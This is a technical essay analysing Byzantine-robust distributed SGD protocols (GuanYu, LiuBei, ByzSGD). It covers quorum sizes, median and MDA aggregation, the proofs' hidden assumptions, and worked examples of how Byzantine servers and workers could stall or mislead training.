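The GuanYu experiments used six servers, one of them Byzantine, and eighteen workers, five of them Byzantine. These are the smallest groups that meet the requirement of 3f + 3 machines in each role, so the limits on quorum size allow only one size for each quorum.

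| Round | Message | Replies awaited | Honest replies, at least | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | models, from servers to workers | 5 of 6 | 4 | median |
| 2 | gradients, from workers to servers | 13 of 18 | 8 | Multi-Krum |
| 3 | updated models, between servers | 5 of 6 | 4 | median |

We can reuse the one-parameter loss (θ − 3)²/2, whose gradient is θ − 3, and ignore mini-batch noise. The five honest servers hold −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the sixth server, F, is Byzantine. The learning rate is 0.1.

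In round 1, F sends 100 to one worker. If that worker doesn't receive the −0.2 in time, it has −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 100, and the median is 0.1. The average would be 20.04, which would change the gradient from about −3 to about 17 and push the model the wrong way. The median of five models, at most one of them hostile, lies between the second-lowest and the second-highest honest value. So whatever F sends, and whichever models come late, every honest worker computes its gradient at a model between −0.1 and 0.1. This prevents the attack from the first section, in which an equivocating server made honest gradients cancel by sending 0 to some workers and 6 to others.

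The honest gradients in round 2 therefore lie between −3.1 and −2.9. A server waits for thirteen gradients, of which up to five may be hostile, and Multi-Krum scores each one on its 13 − 5 − 2 = 6 nearest neighbours. An honest gradient has at least seven other honest ones in the quorum, all within 0.2 of it, so its score is at most 6 × 0.2² = 0.24. A hostile gradient has at most four other hostile ones in the quorum, so at least two of its six neighbours are honest. If its distance from the nearest honest gradient is D, its score is at least 2D². If the server averages the six gradients with the lowest scores, a hostile gradient is included only if 2D² ≤ 0.24, because at least eight honest ones score 0.24 or less. D is then at most 0.35, so the average lies between −3.45 and −2.55, and every honest server moves its model up towards 3.

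The Byzantine workers can still send different gradients to different servers, which in this example can push two honest servers' models up to 0.09 further apart in one step. The first two rounds can't close the gap, because workers compute gradients at the medians of the models they receive, and no gradient depends on any one server's model. Without a third round, the gaps would add up from step to step.

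Round 3 is meant to narrow the gaps between the honest servers' models. Suppose that every honest server got a combined gradient of −3, so that the updated models are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If F sends −100 to the server with 0.1, that server takes the median of its own value, F's value and three honest values of at least 0.2, so the result is at least 0.2. By the same reasoning, the server with 0.5 ends up with at most 0.4. The exchange cuts the spread from 0.4 to at most 0.2, whatever F sends. With less favourable values the spread may not shrink, but F can never widen it.

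### What the proof claims

The GuanYu paper claims that training converges as long as fewer than a third of the servers and fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. Converging here means that the honest servers' models approach each other and the gradient of the loss at those models tends to zero. The gradient is also zero at a poor local minimum, so convergence doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

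GuanYu's convergence proof builds on a result by Blanchard and colleagues for training with one honest server. They show that the usual convergence proof for SGD still works if the aggregation rule meets two conditions. The inner product of its expected output with the true gradient g must be at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖² for some angle α below 90 degrees, so that updates go downhill on average, and the rule must not amplify the noise too much. The proof for GuanYu must then show that, from some step on, every honest server behaves as if it were that single honest server.

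Most of the assumptions are the usual ones for SGD, and the group's later papers use them too:

- Workers draw their data from the same distribution, and their gradients are independent, right on average and limited in their average error.
- The loss is positive and smooth, and its gradient is Lipschitz continuous.
- The noise in the gradients may grow with the size of the model's parameters, but only at a limited rate.
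- Very far from the origin, the loss slopes upwards as one moves further out. Adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss ensures this.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, as with ηₜ = 1/t. The model can then travel any distance it needs to, while the accumulated noise stays finite.

The first of these assumptions excludes many of the hospitals and banks that motivate the work, since their data differ. The whole argument for the servers also depends on a less common assumption.

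### Alignment, and the race between noise and the median

GuanYu's proof assumes that after some training step, the honest servers' models become roughly aligned, which seems to mean that the differences between the models point along nearly the same line. This makes the median much easier to analyse. For example, the models (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8) lie on one line, and their coordinate-wise median is the middle model, (2, 4). In this case, even a model with a million parameters behaves like a single number, and it is simple to show that medians of single numbers get closer together. Without alignment, the straight-line distance between two servers' models need not shrink.

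The intuition behind the proof is that training has two phases. At first the learning rate is high and each server applies a slightly different combined gradient, so noise and hostile gradients push the models apart faster than the medians can pull them together. The push is proportional to the learning rate, while the pull is proportional to the distance between the models and doesn't depend on the learning rate. As the learning rate falls, the pull becomes stronger than the push, and the models move closer together.

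For example, suppose each step adds 10η to the spread between the honest models, where η is the learning rate, and each exchange then halves the spread. With η = 0.1, the spread starts at zero and grows to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, levelling off at 1. If the learning rate later drops to 0.001, the spread shrinks toward 0.01. With a constant learning rate, the spread would level off at 10η instead of shrinking to zero, so the claim that the models meet in the limit depends on the falling rate.

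The weakness of the alignment assumption is that, unlike an assumption about the loss function or the data, it depends on how training goes, which the adversary can influence. Whether the honest models line up depends partly on the gradients that Byzantine workers send to different servers, and an adversary who knows the proof has a reason to send gradients that spread the models in several directions. Independent noise doesn't produce alignment, because independent random vectors in a space with 1.75 million dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Alignment would have to come from the shape of the loss or from errors that the servers share.

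### What LiuBei's authors objected to

Three of GuanYu's four authors wrote the LiuBei paper, which criticizes their earlier design for assuming a limit on the distance between honest servers' models. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that this assumption "cannot be fulfilled in some cases". LiuBei enforces such a limit by having its servers exchange models periodically.

They also object to the third round, in which every server sends a whole model to every other server. Each step also needs three robust aggregations, one at the workers and two at the servers, where ordinary training needs a single average. Their third complaint is the number of machines needed for asynchrony. LiuBei deals with all three but assumes a synchronous network.

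### The assumption that replaced alignment

ByzSGD keeps the asynchronous network and drops the alignment assumption. Its proof measures the spread of the models differently, by adding up the gap between the highest and lowest honest values in every entry, and it replaces the assumption about the models with one about the network. In each exchange, every honest server receives messages from only some of the others in time. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every possible pattern of who receives from whom has at least a fixed probability ρ > 0. Some of these patterns bring the models closer together, whatever the Byzantine servers send, so the spread shrinks on average if such patterns keep occurring.

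With six servers and a quorum of five, each honest server hears from either three or all four of the other honest servers, which can happen in five ways. This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible patterns across the five honest servers, so ρ is at most 1/3,125.

This is a better assumption than alignment, because an engineer can examine a network to judge whether it holds, and a Byzantine machine has no direct control over other machines' messages. But it can easily be false. If one hospital has the slowest connection and the Byzantine server always answers promptly, the other servers will always fill their quorums without that hospital, so the patterns in which they receive its messages have probability zero. The proof needs only some of the patterns, so training might still work, but the theorem as stated wouldn't cover this case.

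The new proof has another gap. Besides ρ, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the gradient at every honest server's model is larger than 9(n_w − f_w)σ′ plus a second term, where σ′ limits the average error of one worker's gradient. The second term grows with the number of parameters and with 1/ρ. With 18 workers, of which five are Byzantine, the first term alone is 117σ′. So the proof shows that updates go downhill while the gradient is more than a hundred times as large as one worker's error, but the theorem concludes that the gradient tends to zero. The argument that the servers reach a flat point of the loss therefore stops working long before they get there, though the argument that they draw together doesn't depend on this condition.

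### The attack test

The GuanYu experiments used an image classifier with about 1.75 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The Byzantine machines sent corrupted models and gradients, or sent inconsistent ones to different recipients. GuanYu converged under attack, while plain TensorFlow, the machine-learning framework it is built on, failed to learn.

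The result is some evidence that the protocol works as described, including against equivocation, which few other tests of the time covered. The comparison with plain TensorFlow is weak, though, because plain TensorFlow averages the gradients on one server and was certain to fail. A comparison with Multi-Krum on one honest server, or with GuanYu without its third round, would have shown how much each part of the protocol contributes.

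El Mhamdi and colleagues later ran GuanYu again as a baseline for LiuBei, with 20 workers and no attacks. It learned at the same rate per update as LiuBei, and both ended around 5% less accurate than plain TensorFlow. The baseline had five servers, supposedly enough to tolerate one Byzantine server, although GuanYu's own condition requires six. The missing server didn't affect safety in this run because there was no attack. The paper tests LiuBei under several attacks but never GuanYu, so it doesn't show how GuanYu behaves under attack.

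The attacks in GuanYu's test were also crude. Corrupted vectors tend to lie far from the honest ones, which makes them the kind that robust rules are designed to remove. By May 2019, researchers already knew of a subtler attack, *A Little Is Enough*, in which the Byzantine workers shift every entry of their gradients by an amount small enough to be hidden by the noise in the honest gradients. The group used this attack in both later papers. Even with MDA, which tolerates more noise than Multi-Krum, it cut accuracy from 67% to around 40% when 8 of 20 workers were Byzantine.

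There are good reasons to think that GuanYu would have done badly against such an attack. Krum's guarantee holds only if the honest gradients are not too noisy. The typical distance of an honest gradient from the true gradient, divided by the length of the true gradient, must be less than 1/η, where

η² = 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ].

For 18 gradients, five of them hostile, Krum's guarantee allows a ratio of at most about 0.08. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the same figure and call such a low ratio impractical to achieve, at least with their model and data. They measured the ratio over the first 100 steps of training. With five Byzantine workers and batches of up to 256 images, it exceeded even MDA's limit of about 1.3, so it was more than fifteen times what Krum's guarantee allows. A GuanYu server waits for only thirteen gradients, which lowers Krum's limit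 to about 0.05.

A rough calculation shows how an adversary could use this noise. Let s be the typical distance of an honest gradient from the true one. With more than a million parameters, independent errors are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2s², and an honest gradient's score on six neighbours is about 12s². If the five Byzantine workers all send the same vector, at distance z from the true gradient, each copy has four neighbours at distance zero and two honest ones at a squared distance of about s² + z², so it scores about 2(s² + z²). This is below 12s² when z is less than about 2.2s.

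If s is 1.3 times the length of the true gradient, z can be 2.9 times that length. The Byzantine workers can then send a vector that points in the opposite direction to the true gradient and is 1.9 times as long. A server that averages the six lowest-scoring gradients takes all five copies of this vector and one honest gradient, and moves its model uphill. The medians in rounds 1 and 3 don't help, because the honest servers have all taken nearly the same wrong step and their models agree.

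## Why the median draws the honest servers' models together

ByzSGD keeps GuanYu's third round, in which the servers take medians of one another's models, but runs it only every few hundred steps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this brings the honest servers' models closer together on average, without GuanYu's assumption that the models line up. The idea behind the proof is sound, but it works only if the order in which messages arrive is random, and the proof as printed applies only to much larger groups of servers than the paper recommends.

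### Measuring the distance between models

The obvious measure is the straight-line distance between the two honest models that differ most. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that medians do not necessarily reduce this distance, and in fact it can grow. Suppose six servers train a model with four parameters, one of them, F, is Byzantine, and each server waits for four models. The honest servers hold:

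- A = (1, 1, 1, 0)
- B = (1, 1, 0, 1)
- C = (0, 0, 1, 1)
- D = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- E = (0, 1, 0, 0)

The most distant pairs, such as A and C, are √3 (about 1.73) apart. Server A receives the models of B and C, and F sends it (1, 1, 1, 1). Three of the four values in every position are 1, so A's median is (1, 1, 1, 1). Server D receives the models of C and E, and F sends it zeros. Three of its four values in every position are 0, so D moves to (0, 0, 0, 0). A and D are now 2 apart, farther than any two honest servers were before.

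The proof therefore uses the sum of the honest servers' ranges over all d parameters:

Δ = Σᵢ (highest honest value of parameter i − lowest honest value of parameter i)

In the example every range is 1, so Δ is 4 both before and after the exchange. Δ is at least as large as the straight-line distance between any two honest models, so if Δ shrinks to zero, the models become identical. Δ can be up to d times the greatest such distance, so the proof can overstate how far apart the models are. But using Δ lets the proof treat each parameter separately, as the median does.

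### The median never widens a range

Every quorum contains at least 2f_s + 2 models, and at most f_s of them come from Byzantine servers. Every honest server's median therefore stays within the range of the honest models in each coordinate, whichever messages are late. Since none of these ranges can grow, Δ can't grow either.

This part of the proof needs no assumption about the network, but it isn't enough for training because each training step can widen the ranges again.

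### A pattern of deliveries that narrows the range

Suppose the same six servers, with a quorum of four, are training a single parameter, and the honest servers hold 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10. The range is 10 and its midpoint is 5, so three of the five honest values lie below the midpoint. Suppose the messages from these three servers reach everyone first.

The servers at 0, 1 and 4 then each have the values 0, 1 and 4 and one value from F. If F sends a very low number, the middle two values are 0 and 1 and the median is 0.5. If F sends a very high number, the middle two are 1 and 4 and the median is 2.5. The servers at 9 and 10 have 0, 1, 4 and their own value, so both move to 2.5. All five honest servers end up between 0.5 and 2.5, so their range falls from 10 to at most 2.

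The same argument works in general. Let the honest values range from x_min to x_max, and split the honest servers into those at or below the midpoint and those above it. One group, say the lower one, contains at least half of them. Suppose all the honest values that each server receives come from this group. Counting its own value, at least q_s − f_s of a server's inputs are honest, which is more than half of the quorum. At least one of the two middle inputs is then no higher than the midpoint, and the other is no higher than x_max. Each server's median is therefore at most (x_min + 3x_max)/4, so the new range is at most 3/4 of the old one.

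The rest of the proof is an average over the delivery patterns, meaning the patterns of who receives from whom, each of which has a probability of at least ρ by assumption. A parameter with range R has some favourable pattern, which reduces the range to 3R/4 or less, and no other pattern can increase it. The expected range after the exchange is therefore at most

ρ · (3/4)R + (1 − ρ) · R = (1 − ρ/4) R

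Different parameters may need different patterns, because the messages that help with a parameter that is low on most servers may not help with one that is high on most. But the same ρ works for every parameter, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each exchange also multiplies the expected value of Δ by at most 1 − ρ/4.

### When someone chooses who hears whom

Now suppose that the honest values are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and that an adversary controls both F and the delays. Each server still waits for four models:

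- Each server at 0 receives the other 0, the 5, and a 0 from F. Its values are 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the median is 0.
- Each server at 10 receives the other 10, the 5, and a 10 from F. Its median is 10.
- The server at 5 receives one 0, one 10, and a 5 from F. Its median is 5.

No honest server moves, and the adversary can repeat this in every exchange, so the range can stay at 10 forever. A larger quorum doesn't help. If the servers wait for five models, those at 0 can have 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10, and those at 10 can have 10, 10, 10, 5 and 0. Again none of them moves, although each misses only one honest message.

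An asynchronous network permits this, since every message eventually arrives but some arrive too late to be used. El-Mhamdi and colleagues informally describe their assumption as ruling out permanent network partitions between honest servers, but there is no partition here, because the server at 5 exchanges models with both sides. The single parameter in this example is also perfectly aligned in GuanYu's sense, since all its values lie on one line, so alignment would not have prevented the stall either.

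The proof thus needs random deliveries as well as an asynchronous network. This is a stronger requirement than El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest when they introduce ByzSGD as working "without making any assumptions on node relative speeds and communication delays". A network can violate this requirement even if no attacker controls it. If two servers share one rack in a data centre and two others share another, each server may always receive its neighbour's model first. Byzantine workers can push the two racks' models apart by sending the racks different gradients, and F can then keep the models apart.

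F can also break the assumption as written simply by answering quickly. If its model always arrives first, it takes up one place in every quorum, so a server never receives three honest models from others. Every pattern in which a server does so has probability zero, including the favourable pattern for 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10, in which the quorums of the servers at 9 and 10 contained only honest models.

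The range still narrows. For example, if the servers at 9 and 10 receive 0, 1 and whatever F sends, their medians are at most 5 and 5.5. The other three servers end up between 0.5 and 2.5 as before, so the range falls to at most 5. We should assume that every possible selection of honest senders has some minimum probability, however the Byzantine servers time their replies. This must hold in each exchange regardless of what happened in earlier ones, because an adversary who has seen the current models knows which selections would help it.

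### How small ρ is

GuanYu's six servers allow 3,125 delivery patterns with a quorum of five and 100,000 with a quorum of four. With a quorum of four, each honest server receives either two or three of the other four honest models in time. It can receive two in six ways and three in four ways, so each server has ten possibilities and the five honest servers together have 10⁵ patterns. Therefore ρ is at most 0.00001, and one exchange is guaranteed to reduce the expected range by only 0.00025 per cent.

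The table gives the same calculation for other systems. The last column shows how many exchanges would halve the spread at the proven rate in the best case for ρ, where all patterns are equally likely.

| Servers | Byzantine | Quorum | Delivery patterns | Exchanges to halve the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 256 | about 710 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 3,125 | about 8,700 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 100,000 | about 277,000 |
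| 8 | 2 | 6 | 16.8 million | about 47 million |

In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' runs, the servers exchange models every 333 steps for around 1,400 steps, or about four times in total. The proven rate is too slow to matter over so few exchanges, so if the median keeps the models together in such a run, it must pull them together much faster than the theorem guarantees.

The range probably shrinks faster than the lemma guarantees, because the proof counts only one favourable pattern per parameter when there may be many. One example is the set of values 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, which stalled under an adversary. F can keep the range at 10 only if at least one server ends at 0 and another at 10. To end at 0, a server needs both honest zeros and F's value among its four inputs, and to end at 10 it needs both honest tens and F's value. F can achieve both in 38,926 of the 100,000 possible patterns. In the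 other 61,074, the range falls to 7.5 or less whatever F sends. If all patterns are equally likely, the expected range after one exchange is therefore at most about 8.5, while the lemma's bound is 9.999975.

The median can work well on a network whose delays vary a lot from one exchange to the next. If the same links are fast and slow every time, the average over delivery patterns is not very informative, and the result depends on which patterns occur.

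### Contraction against drift

El-Mhamdi and colleagues then have to show that the medians outpace the drift caused by training. They follow Δ through one step:

1. Each worker takes the median of several servers' models, which lies within the honest range for every parameter. Two honest workers' models are therefore at most Δ apart.
2. The gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant l, so the true gradients at these models differ by at most lΔ. Mini-batch noise adds an expected difference of at most 2hσ′, where h is the number of honest workers and σ′ limits the average error of one worker's gradient.
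3. The servers combine the gradients with MDA. Its output is always within the honest gradients' diameter of some honest gradient, so two servers' combined gradients are at most three diameters apart.
4. Each server multiplies its combined gradient by the learning rate η and updates its model. Adding up the possible differences over all d parameters multiplies the bound by d.

After an exchange, the expected spread is then at most

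(1 + 3dηl − ρ/4) Δ + 6dηhσ′

The spread shrinks only once 3dηl is smaller than ρ/4. This must happen eventually, because the learning rate η falls towards zero during training and ρ does not. From then on, the spread falls at roughly the same rate as η.

The bound can take a very long time to start shrinking. The classifier that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use by default has 1,756,426 parameters. With five servers, ρ is at most 1/256, and if l is 1, η must be below about 1 in 5.4 billion before the bound shrinks. With a learning rate of 1/t, that takes 5.4 billion steps. Part of this wait comes from a crude estimate in step 4, which allows every parameter to change by as much as the whole gradient. With four honest servers, a more careful sum replaces d by about 3√d and shortens the wait to roughly 12 million steps. The theorem still only describes the limit of very long training, and it gives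 no useful figure for the spread in a normal run.

The formula also applies to servers that exchange models after every step, whereas ByzSGD's servers let their models drift for hundreds of steps between exchanges. There is also a slip in the last step of the derivation, where El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the spread ends up proportional to 24dlη/ρ, which omits the noise σ′. Substituting the terms of their own inequality gives 48dhσ′η/ρ. The spread still goes to zero with η, but it also depends on how noisy the workers' gradients are, as one would expect.

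### How many servers the proof covers

The contraction lemma in the appendix of the ByzSGD paper does not cover the 3f_s + 2 servers that the main text requires, because it sets a stricter upper limit on the quorum:

2f_s + 2 ≤ q_s ≤ (n_s − f_s)/2

Both limits can hold only if n_s is at least 5f_s + 4. To tolerate one Byzantine server, the proof as printed needs nine servers, not five, and each of them may wait for only four models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use at most six servers in their experiments. In an asynchronous network, their algorithm also has each server wait for n_s − f_s models, which is twice the lemma's limit, so the lemma as printed does not cover the algorithm as printed for any number of servers.

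The limit is stricter than the argument requires. In the favourable pattern, every server receives models from the same q_s − f_s honest servers, which must all belong to the larger of the two groups. That group contains at least half of the n_s − f_s honest servers, rounded up, so it is enough for q_s − f_s, rather than q_s, to be no larger than this half. With a quorum of 2f_s + 2, this reduces the number of servers needed to 3f_s + 3, or six for one Byzantine server, as in the example with the values 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10. The weaker condition still doesn't cover six servers that wait for five models.

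Dropping the requirement that all honest inputs come from the larger group closes the gap. With an even quorum, it is enough that half of each server's inputs come from that group. Suppose the larger group is the lower one. The lower of the two middle inputs is then no higher than the midpoint of the range. The upper one is no higher than x_max, because at most f_s inputs, fewer than half of the quorum, can exceed x_max. The median is again at most (x_min + 3x_max)/4. With an odd quorum, more than half of the inputs must come from the larger group, and the median is then no higher than the midpoint. The larger group has enough members in both cases, because it contains at least half of the n_s − f_s honest servers and the quorum is never larger than n_s − f_s.

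| Requirement on the favourable pattern | Servers needed | For one Byzantine server |
|---|---|---|
| As printed: q_s ≤ (n_s − f_s)/2 | 5f_s + 4 | 9 |
| q_s − f_s ≤ (n_s − f_s)/2, rounded up | 3f_s + 3 | 6 |
| Half of each server's inputs from the larger group | 3f_s + 2 | 5 |

So the paper's count of 3f_s + 2 is correct for this step, for every quorum its main text allows, provided that deliveries are random. The loosened pattern also allows for Byzantine servers that always answer first.

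The abstract of the journal version, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues published in *Distributed Computing* in 2022, still requires more than 3f_s + 1 servers. It calls this asymptotically optimal, whereas the 2020 version called it "optimal". The new wording is more accurate because the smallest possible number is 3f_s + 1. Anyone who relies on the journal proof should check that its contraction lemma allows a quorum of n_s − f_s.

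### Rules that work in any order of delivery

The median stalls because it follows the majority of the values a server receives, and F can send the values needed to form that majority. The approximate agreement protocols from the 1980s avoid this by discarding extreme values. With six servers, one of them Byzantine, each server can wait for five values, drop the lowest and the highest, and move to the midpoint between the lowest and highest of the remaining three.

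Suppose the five honest servers start at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. A server at 0 that has the values 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10 keeps 0, 0 and 5, and moves to 2.5. A server at 10 that has 0, 5, 10, 10 and 10 moves to 7.5. All five honest servers end up between 2.5 and 7.5, whatever F sends and whichever message comes late, so their range shrinks from 10 to at most 5 in a single exchange.

When n is at least 5f + 1 and each server waits for n − f values, any two honest servers have at least 2f + 1 honest values in common. The median of those common values always survives when a server discards its f lowest and f highest inputs. Each server's remaining values therefore span an interval that contains this median and lies within the range of the honest values. The midpoints of the two intervals are at most half that range apart.

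This rule requires no extra messages and no assumption about probabilities, but it needs six servers to tolerate one Byzantine server and eleven to tolerate two, whereas ByzSGD needs five and eight. GuanYu's six servers and quorum of five would already be enough for this rule. The midpoint also reacts more strongly than the median to an honest server that has drifted from the others, though this matters little while the models are close together.

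Extra messages can replace the extra servers. In reliable broadcast, each machine repeats the values it receives to all the others, and accepts a value only after enough others have repeated the same one. With 3f + 1 machines, two honest machines then never accept different values from the same sender, so a Byzantine server can no longer get one side to accept 0 and the other 10. In the protocol of Abraham, Amit and Dolev, each machine also reports which values it has accepted, and waits until it has accepted every value reported by n − f machines. Any two honest machines then share at least one honest report, and therefore at least n − f values, which again keeps the midpoints at most half the range apart.

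*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020), by the group that designed ByzSGD, presents two protocols for asynchronous networks where every machine holds its own data and no machine is trusted. The first combines reliable broadcast with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards extreme values in each position and averages the rest. It needs only 3f + 1 machines. The second uses MDA and needs at least 6f + 1, but its result is closer to the average of the honest vectors, which matters when the machines' data differ.

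Equivocation can stall medians even in a synchronous network, where every honest message arrives on time. In *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues give an example in which each client moves to the median of the subset of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter. If half of the honest clients hold one vector and half hold another, the Byzantine clients can send each half its own vector back, and neither half ever moves. They instead have clients use reliable broadcast, compute a box that contains every possible median, and move to the middle of that box. They prove that this converges when fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine.

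The same attack works on synchronous ByzSGD, even with the five servers it requires. Suppose the four honest servers hold 0, 0, 10 and 10, and F sends each one its own value back. Each honest server then has three copies of its value out of five, so the median is the value it already holds. Random delivery can't bring the two groups together, because every honest server always receives every honest model.

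Byzantine workers can create such a split on purpose by sending one gradient to the first two servers and a different one to the other two. The servers in each pair then receive the same gradients and apply the same updates, so each pair stays together while the two pairs drift apart. Adding honest servers does not prevent this, since F can decide the majority on both sides whenever the honest servers divide evenly.

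## ByzSGD: synchronising the servers only every few hundred steps

GuanYu's servers exchange whole models after every update. ByzSGD's servers do so only once every T updates, and T was 333 in the experiments. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues presented ByzSGD at a conference on distributed computing in August 2020. Their full 2020 paper merges the GuanYu and LiuBei papers, and they announced that they would retract the LiuBei paper as a separate work. ByzSGD therefore has an asynchronous variant, based on GuanYu, and a synchronous one, based on LiuBei. The servers run the same loop in both, but the workers obtain their models differently.

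### The asynchronous loop

All honest servers generate the same random starting model from a shared seed and calculate T. In each training step t:

1. Every server sends its model to every worker. Each worker waits for the first q_s models, takes their coordinate-wise median and computes a mini-batch gradient at that median.
2. Every worker sends its gradient to every server. Each server waits for the first q_w gradients, combines them with MDA and updates its model with the result.
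3. If t is a multiple of T, every server also sends its updated model to the other servers. Each server waits for q_s models, counting its own, and replaces its model with their median.

Servers don't communicate with each other during the scatter phase, and a step that includes the third round is a gather step. The server quorum must satisfy 2f_s + 2 ≤ q_s ≤ n_s − f_s and the worker quorum 2f_w + 1 ≤ q_w ≤ n_w − f_w. The smallest system that tolerates one Byzantine server and three Byzantine workers has five servers and ten workers. In that system, a worker waits for four models and a server waits for seven gradients. MDA then compares the 35 possible subsets of four gradients and averages the subset whose gradients are closest together.

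Apart from the rarer exchange, the main change from GuanYu is that MDA replaces Multi-Krum, which needs a larger quorum and less noisy gradients.

The servers don't synchronise their models during a scatter phase. Every worker sends its gradient to all the servers, so the honest gradients push all the models in roughly the same direction. But the models can still drift apart, because the servers don't all receive the same gradients in time and a Byzantine worker can send a different gradient to each server.

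### How far one step can push two servers apart

MDA limits this drift. As the previous section showed, its outputs on two honest servers differ by at most three times the diameter of the honest gradients.

Attackers can get close to this limit. Suppose the loss is again (θ − 3)²/2 and all honest workers compute gradients near θ = 0. Two servers both receive the honest gradients −3.5, −3.2, −2.8 and −2.5, which have a diameter of 1. The three Byzantine workers all send −4.4 to the first server. The tightest subset there is the three hostile gradients and −3.5, with a diameter of 0.9, so MDA returns their average, −4.175. The Byzantine workers all send −1.6 to the second server, where MDA averages the three hostile gradients with −2.5 and returns −1.825. The two outputs differ by 2.35 times the diameter of the honest gradients.

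Both servers still move θ up towards 3, and with a learning rate of 0.001 their models end up only 0.00235 apart. But the attackers can repeat this at every step. If the honest gradients keep the same range, the models will be about 0.78 apart after 333 steps.

### Where 333 comes from

El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive the longest safe scatter phase as follows:

1. Two honest servers start from the same model. After τ steps, the distance between their models is at most the sum of 3ηₜ times the honest gradients' diameter over those steps, where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t.
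2. The gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant l, so gradients computed at two models differ by at most l times the distance between the models.
3. The learning rate never rises, so the initial rate η can stand in for all later ones.
4. Suppose that no two honest models are ever more than K apart. The distance between the two servers' models is then at most 3ηlKτ.
5. This is no larger than K as long as τ is at most 1/(3ηl).

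The limit is therefore

T ≤ 1/(3ηl)

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give 333 as the largest value this rule allows in their setup, but they don't state η or l. A learning rate η of 0.001 and a Lipschitz constant l of 1 give 1/0.003, which rounds down to 333 steps. These values are only a likely reconstruction, because other pairs with the same product also give 333.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody can calculate the constant l exactly for a large neural network. Training can run smoothly even when l is large. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature l, gradient descent is stable whenever ηl is below 2, so a learning rate of 0.001 works for any l below 2,000. But at that learning rate, the rule limits T to 33 if l is 10, and if l is above 333, even an exchange after every step is too infrequent.

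### What the derivation leaves out

Step 2 holds for exact gradients, but the workers send mini-batch gradients, which differ even when all workers use the same model. In the example above, the honest gradients ranged from −3.5 to −2.5 because of noise alone. The derivation omits this noise, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues include it later in the paper, when they bound the drift for their convergence proof.

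Without noise, all honest gradients at the same model are identical. If all servers start the first scatter phase from the same model, MDA therefore returns that gradient whatever the Byzantine workers send, and the servers' models stay identical throughout the phase. Later phases start with whatever gap the last gather step left between the models, which the derivation doesn't include.

Step 4 also assumes the limit that the derivation is meant to establish. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the algorithm enforces the limit by gathering often enough, but the formula is supposed to determine how often is enough. K cancels out, so the formula gives the same T whatever the permitted distance. The derivation also assumes that the workers' medians are no further apart than the servers' models, but the four-parameter example in the previous section shows that they can be.

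A corrected calculation gives T a clearer meaning. Let N be the largest distance between honest gradients that workers compute at the same model. If the servers' models are s apart, the honest gradients are at most N + ls apart, and one step can increase s by 3η(N + ls). Starting from identical models, the bound on the honest gradients' spread grows by a factor of 1 + 3ηl per step. With ηl = 0.001, it reaches 1.35N after 100 steps, 2.7N after 333 and 20N after 1,000. (This still ignores the problem with the medians.)

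The rule keeps drift between the servers from increasing the noise in the gradients by more than a factor of about e, or 2.7. It doesn't mark a point where training suddenly becomes unsafe. The added noise may be acceptable if the gradients started well within MDA's tolerance, but if they started near its limit, drift could push them past it long before step 333.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem concludes that at every honest server the gradient of the loss tends to zero:

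‖∇L(θₜ)‖ → 0 as t → ∞

The proof combines two results. One is that the honest servers' models draw together, which the previous section examined. The other is that each server's movement, including the effect of the gather step, points downhill on average. For the second result, El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare a server's movement, divided by the learning rate, with the true gradient g at its model. They show that the expected inner product of the two is at least

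‖g‖² − B‖g‖, where B = 9(n_w − f_w)σ′ + Cdl²/ρ

σ′, d and ρ have the same meaning as in the previous section, and C is an unspecified constant. Of the nine units of noise, three come from MDA and six from the median among servers, which may move a server's model by as much as the updated models differ. The term with d and ρ comes from the remaining spread between the servers.

The server moves downhill on average only if ‖g‖ is larger than B, which is why the proof needs the lower limit on the gradient described in the GuanYu section. That limit contradicts the theorem's conclusion, so if the rest of the proof is sound, the theorem as stated applies to no training run.

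The proof does support a weaker claim, that the gradient must at some point come down to about B. As long as the gradient is clearly larger than B, each step lowers the loss on average. The learning rates add up to infinity, so if the gradient stayed that large, the loss would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show that the gradient then stays near B or falls further.

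Even this claim has little practical value because B is enormous. For the default classifier and five servers, d/ρ is at least 450 million. Much of that comes from crude estimates, and a more careful proof could probably make it much smaller.

In their 2020 abstract, El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that the median among servers ensures "learning convergence". In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, they changed this to "safe and lively learning", though they still describe ByzSGD as guaranteeing convergence.

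### Gathering less often than the proof does

The previous section noted that the proof assumes an exchange after every step, but it is easy to extend to one exchange every T steps. Drift then builds up over T steps, so the bound on the spread shrinks only if 3dηlT, rather than 3dηl, is smaller than ρ/4. With T = 333, the learning rate must fall to about 1 in 1.8 trillion instead of 1 in 5.4 billion.

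Because the learning rate η tends to zero, it eventually becomes small enough for the contraction to overtake the drift, so the models still meet in the limit. This works only if T stays the same throughout training. If the servers recalculated T from the current learning rate, a rate ten times smaller would allow phases ten times longer. The product ηT would then never fall, and the contraction would never overtake the drift. ByzSGD's servers avoid this problem by calculating T once, at the start.

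### Workers with different data

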